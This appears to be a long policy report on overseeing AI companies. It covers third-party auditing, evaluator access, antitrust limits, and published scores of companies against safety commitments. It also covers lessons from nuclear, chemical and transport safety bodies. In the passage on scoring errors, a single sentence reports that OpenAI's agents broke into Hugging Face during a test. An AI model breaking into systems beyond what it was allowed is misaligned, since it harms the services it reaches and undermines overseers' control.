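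Who chooses the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Smoke is also much easier to measure than an AI model's danger, and repeating a measurement helps only if there is a right answer to compare it with. Still, an advisory body could copy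 the arrangement by collecting fees from AI developers and assigning the auditors itself.

Many people who argue for AI auditing would gain from it. Desai's firm sells AI assurance. Lawfare mentions a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for a "regulatory market" in which private auditors compete. Nguyen and colleagues work for think tanks and suggest giving evaluation work to RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which are similar research and advocacy organisations. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but they all recommend more auditing, so a body that takes their advice should ask for evidence that audits find faults.

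### Who sees the evidence?

Evaluators mostly depend on companies' goodwill for access to models. Nguyen and colleagues report that developers grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing access to the next model. Hassabis proposes that companies submit each frontier model up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing it in the United States. But a release rule would not cover models that a company uses only internally, so Nguyen and colleagues want evaluators to have access to those as well.

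Wide access creates a security problem, because a body that could examine every laboratory's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Some findings, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, could themselves be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. The public would see ratings, the company would see confidential findings about its own model, and officials with security clearance would see details of the most dangerous capabilities.

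The public would then have to trust a rating without seeing most of the evidence for it. The body could help by publishing its methods, what it was allowed to examine and how many findings it withheld. It should also define in advance what counts as secret, because Nguyen and colleagues warn that national security classifications expand when nobody has defined them.

Companies may also withhold evidence for fear of lawsuits. Confidentiality might make them more candid, but a promise of confidentiality does not normally protect files from a subpoena. Only a legislature could reliably protect the body's files, and such a law could also keep evidence from people a model had harmed. A narrower law could protect the body's own assessments while still letting courts obtain the company's original test records.

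### Can competitors agree on safety?

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In September, Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that frontier laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", business slang for protecting a company from competition.

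Whether the companies need an antitrust waiver depends on what they agree to do. Courts usually judge joint standard-setting by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, so an agreement on how to test for biological risks would probably be lawful without a waiver. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier legally, because it resembles competitors agreeing to restrict supply. Amodei has called for both common standards and a slower pace, and Ferguson's suspicion is easier to justify when applied to the slower pace.

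The standards body can be liable as well as its members. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of a leading maker of boiler safety devices was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its reply suggested that a new competitor's device was unsafe. His company's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying the device. The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done, even though the society gained nothing from their actions.

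An AI body that relied on employees of Google or OpenAI to interpret its standards would run the same risk. The body could require those employees to recuse themselves when a question affects a competitor, and have people without a commercial interest sign the answer. A 2004 law also limits the damages that some standards organisations can face, provided they notify the government and follow procedures that include openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body controlled by three companies might not qualify.

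### Would it keep smaller companies out?

Some people in the industry worry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models, who publish their model weights for anyone to use. If an audit cost $10 million a year whatever the company's size, it would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. The founders could also write criteria around procedures they already have, so that only their competitors would need to change.

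The best reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. Anthropic has suggested such thresholds for federal law. The framework behind its draft bill covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). At $500 million in revenue, the same audit would cost 2% of revenue. The Authority's first round would also apply mainly to its founders, if Li's account of its scope is right. Shared testing tools could also make safety work cheaper for small developers, who can't afford to build their own.

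Exempting small companies addresses much of the argument about cost, but they may still lose business if banks and government departments buy only from certified developers. The Authority could let them apply voluntarily at a reduced fee. Another problem is that Meta and many open-model developers may be absent while the founders write standards that could later apply to them. Giving these developers votes from the start would protect them better than an exemption, which ends when they grow.

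Open models pose a harder question than small companies do. If a criterion requires a developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, every open model fails, because nobody can recall weights that other people have copied. Developers of open models could reasonably object that their competitors had written a rule that shut them out of the market. The founders could also reasonably reply that a model nobody can withdraw is more dangerous when something goes wrong. A fairer criterion would apply only to models that exceeded a stated danger threshold in testing, and would require stricter tests before release if the developer could not withdraw the model afterwards. Open models below the threshold would then pass. Companies would still disagree about where to set the threshold, which is a good reason not to let the founders set it alone.

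## How have AI companies scored against their promises?

While the companies discuss a body that might clarify their old promises, outside researchers have already written their own criteria and published scores. The most direct attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scores companies on the eight promises made to the White House in 2023. It covers all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

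### How the White House study worked

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, taking the wording of each from the White House text. For example, the promise to guard unreleased model weights became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. A company gets one point or zero on each indicator, and its score is the share of the 30 points it earns.

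The White House text doesn't define what counts as keeping a promise, so the researchers had to decide. In 2023, for example, the companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", but they had no say in the test for this promise. The researchers awarded the point if a company named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

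The researchers counted as evidence only documents that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024. They read blog posts, technical reports, policies and model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits), then used an AI search tool to look for any they had missed. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence for its own score. A company received zero on an indicator if it had published nothing on it or if its documents were inadequate.

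Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement. That is a little generous, because with only two possible scores and companies earning about half the points, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

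### What the study found

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%, or four points. The average was 53%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each.

These top six companies were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. They averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Membership itself raised their scores, because the researchers awarded two of the 30 points, both for sharing information, largely on the basis of belonging to the Forum. But those two points can explain at most seven percentage points of the gap of about 34.

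Early signatories also did better. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The Forum's six members are the July signatories without Inflection, so this is nearly the same finding. Inflection signed early, never joined the Forum and scored 37%, but one company is too few to tell which of the two matters. The researchers suspect that the commitments better suited the first signatories' business practices, in which case neither signing nor joining made much difference.

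| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The highest average in the table is misleading, because companies that made no sound or image models got full credit for marking the output of such models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Anthropic, which made none, received four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, its score would have been 77%, the same as Google's.

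The average score for protecting model weights is uncertain for a different reason. The paper gives it as 23% in the results but 17% in the summary, though it is the lowest of any commitment either way. Palantir's score would account for exactly the difference between the two figures. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero on this commitment, but the score sheet gives it all three points.

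All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

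- Commitments should be precise, stating a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.
- They should fit each company's role, since it makes little sense to ask a company that mostly doesn't develop models to protect model weights.
- They should allow the public to check compliance. For example, each company could publish a report six months after signing that explains what it did about each commitment.

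The third would probably help assessors most, because they would no longer have to search hundreds of documents for evidence that a company could have put in one place. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its actions to its promises, and the researchers recommend that other companies do the same.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers much more than promises in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June from public documents, news reports, tests of the models and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the Institute averaged the grades.

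Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4), and Mistral came last with an F (0.33). xAI and DeepSeek also failed. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which means preparing for extreme risks from future AI systems. None got more than a D+ in that area.

The companies never agreed to these criteria. Some indicators concern voluntary commitments, such as the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, but others reflect the Institute's own view of good conduct. These include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the Institute's questionnaire. A company could therefore keep all its promises and still get a poor grade. The index is better read as expert opinion on how safely companies behave than as a record of whether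 they kept their promises.

The experts could give each indicator whatever weight they liked, and their individual grades are confidential. Readers can't tell whether a C means the experts all thought a company was mediocre or disagreed widely.

A company's average score can also stay almost the same after it withdraws a promise. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, despite dropping its pledge to pause in between. One expert wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still received the highest grade of any company for its framework. The 2026 index also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments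 and put the grades lower down, which was the right choice for readers interested in promises.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

A narrower approach is to score only what companies have written in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies this way on behalf of SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. It uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Companies can earn partial credit, and wording such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

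Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The companies had not agreed to these criteria either, and the researchers describe the criteria as aspirational. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophes. Cohere may therefore have scored low partly because it wrote a different kind of document.

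The researchers also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. This figure is useful to an advisory body because a company can't easily dismiss a practice as impossible when a competitor has already promised it. G42, for instance, commits to a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework, and OpenAI gives its board the power to reverse management's decisions. One criterion had no practice to copy, because none of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

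G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. The paper discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score so that readers can check them, but it would have been better if somebody else had scored G42. Anthropic's 34% was for an earlier policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

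### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is unusually easy to check. Stelling and colleagues name twelve companies that had published one and six that had promised to but hadn't: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Some of these eighteen joined after the summit. Of the sixteen original signatories, ten had published a framework and four had not, and the paper doesn't account for IBM or Samsung. The 2026 index found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework sixteen months after the deadline.

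This is the clearest evidence of broken promises in any of these assessments, because the companies had agreed to the requirement, it had a deadline, and anyone could look for the document. The AI Safety Index also has an indicator for the Seoul commitments, but combines it with nine others into a grade for information sharing, so the grade doesn't show which companies kept this promise.

The Seoul text also called for risk thresholds, but SaferAI scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. SaferAI's criterion is stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score doesn't prove a breach. The scores do suggest that an assessor would struggle to show that any of the twelve had crossed its own threshold.

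### Where the rankings agree and where they don't

A newspaper could truthfully report that OpenAI scored 83%, 33% or a C.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute: July 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
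| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

The percentages in the first two columns measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave a point for what they considered the minimum the public could reasonably expect, while Stelling and colleagues compared young AI companies with industries that have managed serious risks for decades. OpenAI's 33% was the second-highest score any framework received, so the gap between its two percentages doesn't mean that it keeps its promises well but has a terrible safety framework.

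All three assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places. This agreement is reassuring, but the assessments are not independent. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it grades frameworks. All three also depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so they may all partly be measuring willingness to publish.

Whether Google or Meta scores higher depends on the criteria. Google is well ahead in the White House study and the index, but Meta is one percentage point ahead on frameworks, because its framework describes threats in more detail and Google's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Scoring involves so much judgement that a one-point lead is effectively a tie. Even so, Google looks no better than Meta on its written commitments alone, though it looks clearly safer on its overall record.

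IBM's position changes much more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about topics such as their training data and how people use their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that in the 2025 edition IBM scored 95 out of 100, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon came in the middle. But IBM scored only 53% in the White House study, and it isn't among the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored. An advisory body that judged companies mainly on training data disclosure would rank them very differently from one that judged them mainly on dangerous capabilities.

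The AI Safety Index shows that a company's documents and its conduct can earn different scores. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both failed on risk assessment and had published no safety framework. But both got a C- for current harms, where the experts consider how models behave in tests, what incidents have occurred and how the company responded. Meta did better than both on risk assessment and frameworks, but got only a D- for current harms.

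### When a score is wrong

A false negative occurs when a company keeps a promise but gets no credit because it hasn't published the evidence. This probably happened often with model weights. Google, for example, received no point for having a programme to detect insider threats, though a company of its size probably has one and had not described it publicly. If twelve of the sixteen companies had such a programme but only six had published the fact, the study would have reported a rate of 38% instead of the true 75%.

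Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security that could help thieves. Of the 2023 promises, only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish evidence. A zero in the study therefore means that a company hasn't shown that it kept a promise, though it may have done so. Scoring a lack of public evidence as zero is still defensible, because giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt would give the others a reason to stop publishing.

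In a false positive, a company gets credit for a document that it doesn't follow or that has little effect. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. However, Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and the final framework in August, so xAI could argue that it had only a draft at the time. The draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version left these thresholds out, so an assessor who read only that version would have found no such threshold for Grok 4 to breach.

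Meta provides two more examples. Wang and colleagues gave it the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. In the 2026 index, experts thought Meta's written policy on whistleblowing was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. Here, evidence from outside the company corrected the false positive. Experts for the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) saw a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice across the industry.

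Scoring conduct directly also has problems. A widely used chatbot will attract more lawsuits and press coverage than an obscure one that is equally dangerous. Developers can train a model to do well on a known safety test. Much of the conduct that matters most happens inside the company, before anyone else has access to the model. The 2026 index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July, the same month its agents broke into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't show that the ranking was wrong, and the grade was only a C+. But the experts had to work from evidence gathered by early June, most of it public, so they had little chance of predicting what would go wrong inside a test.

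An external auditor with real access could reduce both kinds of error. The auditor could confirm that a security programme exists without publishing its details, and check whether staff follow the company's published policies.

### Did any company change after a score?

Meta is the most promising case of a company improving in response to its score. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, it rose from sixth place to fourth and from a D to a D+, and the Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework. Meta may have been responding to its earlier grade, but the evidence shows only that the improvement came afterward. The same index notes that Meta and four other companies were publishing and updating fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so those deadlines could also explain the change.

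Companies have also become more willing to answer the Institute's questions, at least for a time. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time". Here too, the timing alone doesn't show that the Institute caused the change, and answering a questionnaire is much easier than changing how a company tests its models. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not. Its grade fell from a D to an F in the same edition.

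Four of the companies that the Institute grades most regularly weakened their pledges to pause while it was publishing grades twice a year, which is evidence against the grades having a strong effect. The grades may still have slowed this retreat, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without scrutiny.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kogen of an older ranking, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen read the ranking organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from eleven companies and fourteen civil society groups. Kogen found that the ranking gave campaigners clear, newsworthy findings they could use. If AI scores have a similar effect, they may influence companies mainly through the people who use them to apply pressure. A researcher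 could test this by interviewing AI companies' staff in the same way, or by checking whether companies in an index improve faster than similar companies left out of it.

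## What did safety bodies achieve in nuclear power, chemicals and transport?

AI safety scores are too new to show whether scrutiny makes companies safer, but nuclear power, chemicals and transport have much longer records. In the United States, each has had a safety body that could not fine a company or take away its licence. These bodies differed in what they could inspect, who saw their findings and what happened to companies that ignored them.

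### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the recommendations after the accident had four main themes: management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience, and professionalism. In December 1979, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

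The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in 2011, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in detail. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about twenty people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then a week or two writing and reviewing its report.

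INPO avoids checklists because it thinks they encourage staff to tick boxes. Journalists and courts need nearly the opposite, criteria they can test. INPO can rely on judgement because its inspectors know the work and have extensive access to the plant. It also pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it can hire inspectors as skilled as the staff they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor.

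INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). At an annual conference, its president tells the utilities' chief executives every site's grade in a private room, and anyone whose plant received a 4 must explain why on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, and a former utility executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award. When the National Commission reported, about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

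The chief executives have good reason to care about each other's plants. The title of the main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes their position well. After Three Mile Island, an accident at the worst plant in the country could have ruined the owners of the best one. Executives therefore offered to lend staff to a struggling utility as well as criticising it.

Grades also affect the price of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures plants against damage, is allowed to read the grades at INPO's office and charges better-rated plants less. INPO membership is voluntary in law, but a utility that left would have to show the insurer how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and it could lose its insurance. As of 2011, none had left.

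The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The two organisations remain close. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) shows the NRC's chair, David Wright, on stage with INPO's Jeff Place at the chief executives' conference in November 2025.

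### Peach Bottom: three years of warnings

INPO's findings are normally confidential, but its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became public. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a director of the plant's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). Most of the dates below come from that letter.

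| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO's inspection leads to a 5, the lowest grade |
| October 1986 | A new inspection raises the grade slightly, to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO's inspection leads to another 5 |
| 11 January 1988 | Pate writes to the board |
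| 3 February 1988 | The utility's president resigns |

The National Commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order, but according to Pate's letter, the order followed a report from six General Electric engineers. The utility had hired them to make its control room staff more professional. They saw operators misbehaving, told the utility's managers without result, and then told the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations, also says that the agency acted after checking information it had received that month about operators sleeping and leaving the control room unattended.

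INPO had therefore warned the company privately for more than two years without stopping this behaviour. The National Commission also says that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown. If so, the rule must have come later, because Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first 5.

INPO had more effect after the shutdown. The company at first refused to show it the records of an internal investigation, but gave in when Pate insisted. In the investigation's interviews, staff described video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep. Pate told the board in a letter that the plant was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and that nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also asked the company to give the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC.

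Austin told the NRC on 29 January that management accepted full responsibility. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a watchdog group. The NRC later imposed its largest civil penalty ever on a utility and fined individual operators for the first time.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) tried peer pressure on the company's chief executive, and it failed. The company changed its leaders only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had closed the plant and INPO had taken its complaints to the company's board, its insurer and the NRC. The case is still usually cited as proof of INPO's power, and it did establish INPO's reputation within the industry.

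### Davis-Besse: when the regulator waits too

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the pressurised cooling water. No radiation escaped, but the acid had been corroding the lid for years while INPO and the NRC were both inspecting the plant.

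Greenpeace cites Davis-Besse as evidence against copying INPO, which it says has no public transparency. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but the secrecy does make INPO's part in the failure hard to judge. Outsiders can't easily tell whether inspectors missed the signs and need better methods, or saw them and gave a warning that the company ignored, in which case INPO needs more power.

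The NRC did no better. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid. The company objected, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. Having a regulator to fall back on helps a voluntary body only if the regulator is willing to act, and it may be less willing when a shutdown would cost the company a lot of money.

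### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. The National Commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in its measure of radiation accidents since the 1980s. It concludes that INPO "does appear to have helped", and Rees was more enthusiastic.

Neither could compare members with non-members, because every utility with a reactor joined. The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all companies adopt a programme at once. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody has measured how much.

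### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The chemical industry is easier to study because many companies never joined its programme. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, responded in 1989 by adopting a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to join.

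Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which recommended more than a hundred management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company should cut. A company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by redesigning a factory or, as King and Lenox observe, by using less office paper. Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive, but no outsider had to check it.

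The association could expel a member, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes. It relied on meetings at which executives of leading companies put pressure on the others. One of its board members described this approach as gentle pressure without tough enforcement.

King and Lenox tested whether the velvet glove worked. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, and examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Some of these chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one by the inverse of the amount that a company must report if it spills:

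weight = 1 ÷ reportable quantity in pounds

King and Lenox weighted emissions so that a pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's weighted emissions with what they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same part of the industry.

Members of Responsible Care reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 mainly the non-members sped up their improvement, while members improved no faster than before. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Their evidence against Responsible Care having helped is therefore stronger than their evidence that it did harm.

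### Were members simply harder cases?

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise King and Lenox for not dealing properly with the possibility that companies joined the programme to get help with unusually stubborn pollution problems. Such companies might improve more slowly than others even if the programme works. King and Lenox's control for lasting differences between companies depended on the few that joined or left during the period, and their data on changes in output were poor. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

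Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a company more likely to join Responsible Care without directly changing pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. The method fails if Dow would use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant even without joining, so they ran statistical checks on the assumption that it would not.

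An early draft, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in pollution from membership of the programme. In some versions of the analysis, membership increased toxicity-weighted air pollution relative to output by 7 to 9%. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year. The size of the harm depends on the sample and method, but none of these average estimates shows that membership reduced pollution.

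However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

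One possible reason Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, while a slow release of solvent mostly goes unnoticed, so members shared an interest in preventing accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that accidents did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. Responsible Care may therefore have done more to protect the industry's reputation than to protect people from pollution.

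### Adding outside certification

The obvious way to address criticism of Responsible Care was to have outsiders check its members, and the industry was already moving towards this. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification. According to a federal report that Andrew King cites in an essay for the Tuck School of Business, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

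Later studies don't support that last phrase. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification could still have a small benefit, and there may have been less left to improve if membership had already prevented many accidents.

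Part of the reason may be that the auditors checked whether a company had a working management system, and a company can have a thorough system for managing pollution while emitting as much as before. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors measured the smoke itself, and researchers assigned and paid them. How well outside checking works seems to depend heavily on what the auditors measure and who chooses them.

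Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that joining brought members fewer planned federal workplace safety inspections, and possibly gentler ones. Planned inspections take place without an accident or complaint to prompt them, so they are the most likely to find a problem early. A voluntary programme that leads a regulator to inspect less often could leave workers worse off, unless the programme's own checks are at least as good.

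The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still presents Responsible Care as a success. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. Both figures may well be right, but the 6% cut is weak evidence of the programme's effect without a figure for non-members, the comparison that caused problems for the programme in 2000.

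### Transport: the duty to reply

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does nearly all its work in public but has almost no power to compel change. It cannot write a safety rule, fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Congress created it in 1967 and separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975. It investigates civil aviation accidents and many serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. Its investigators can demand records and examine wreckage, so they don't depend on a company's goodwill, as AI evaluators usually do.

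Federal law holds the Department of Transportation to a form of "comply or explain". When the Board sends the department a recommendation, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must state whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The secretary must also give a timetable for anything the department adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The Board publishes both its recommendation and the reply.

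The Board then grades the reply. It might mark a recommendation "Open—Acceptable Response" while an agency is drafting a rule, and change this to "Closed—Unacceptable Action" if the agency abandons the rule. An agency can't get lasting credit for a promise alone. Anyone can look up the grade years later, even after the officials who made the promise have left.

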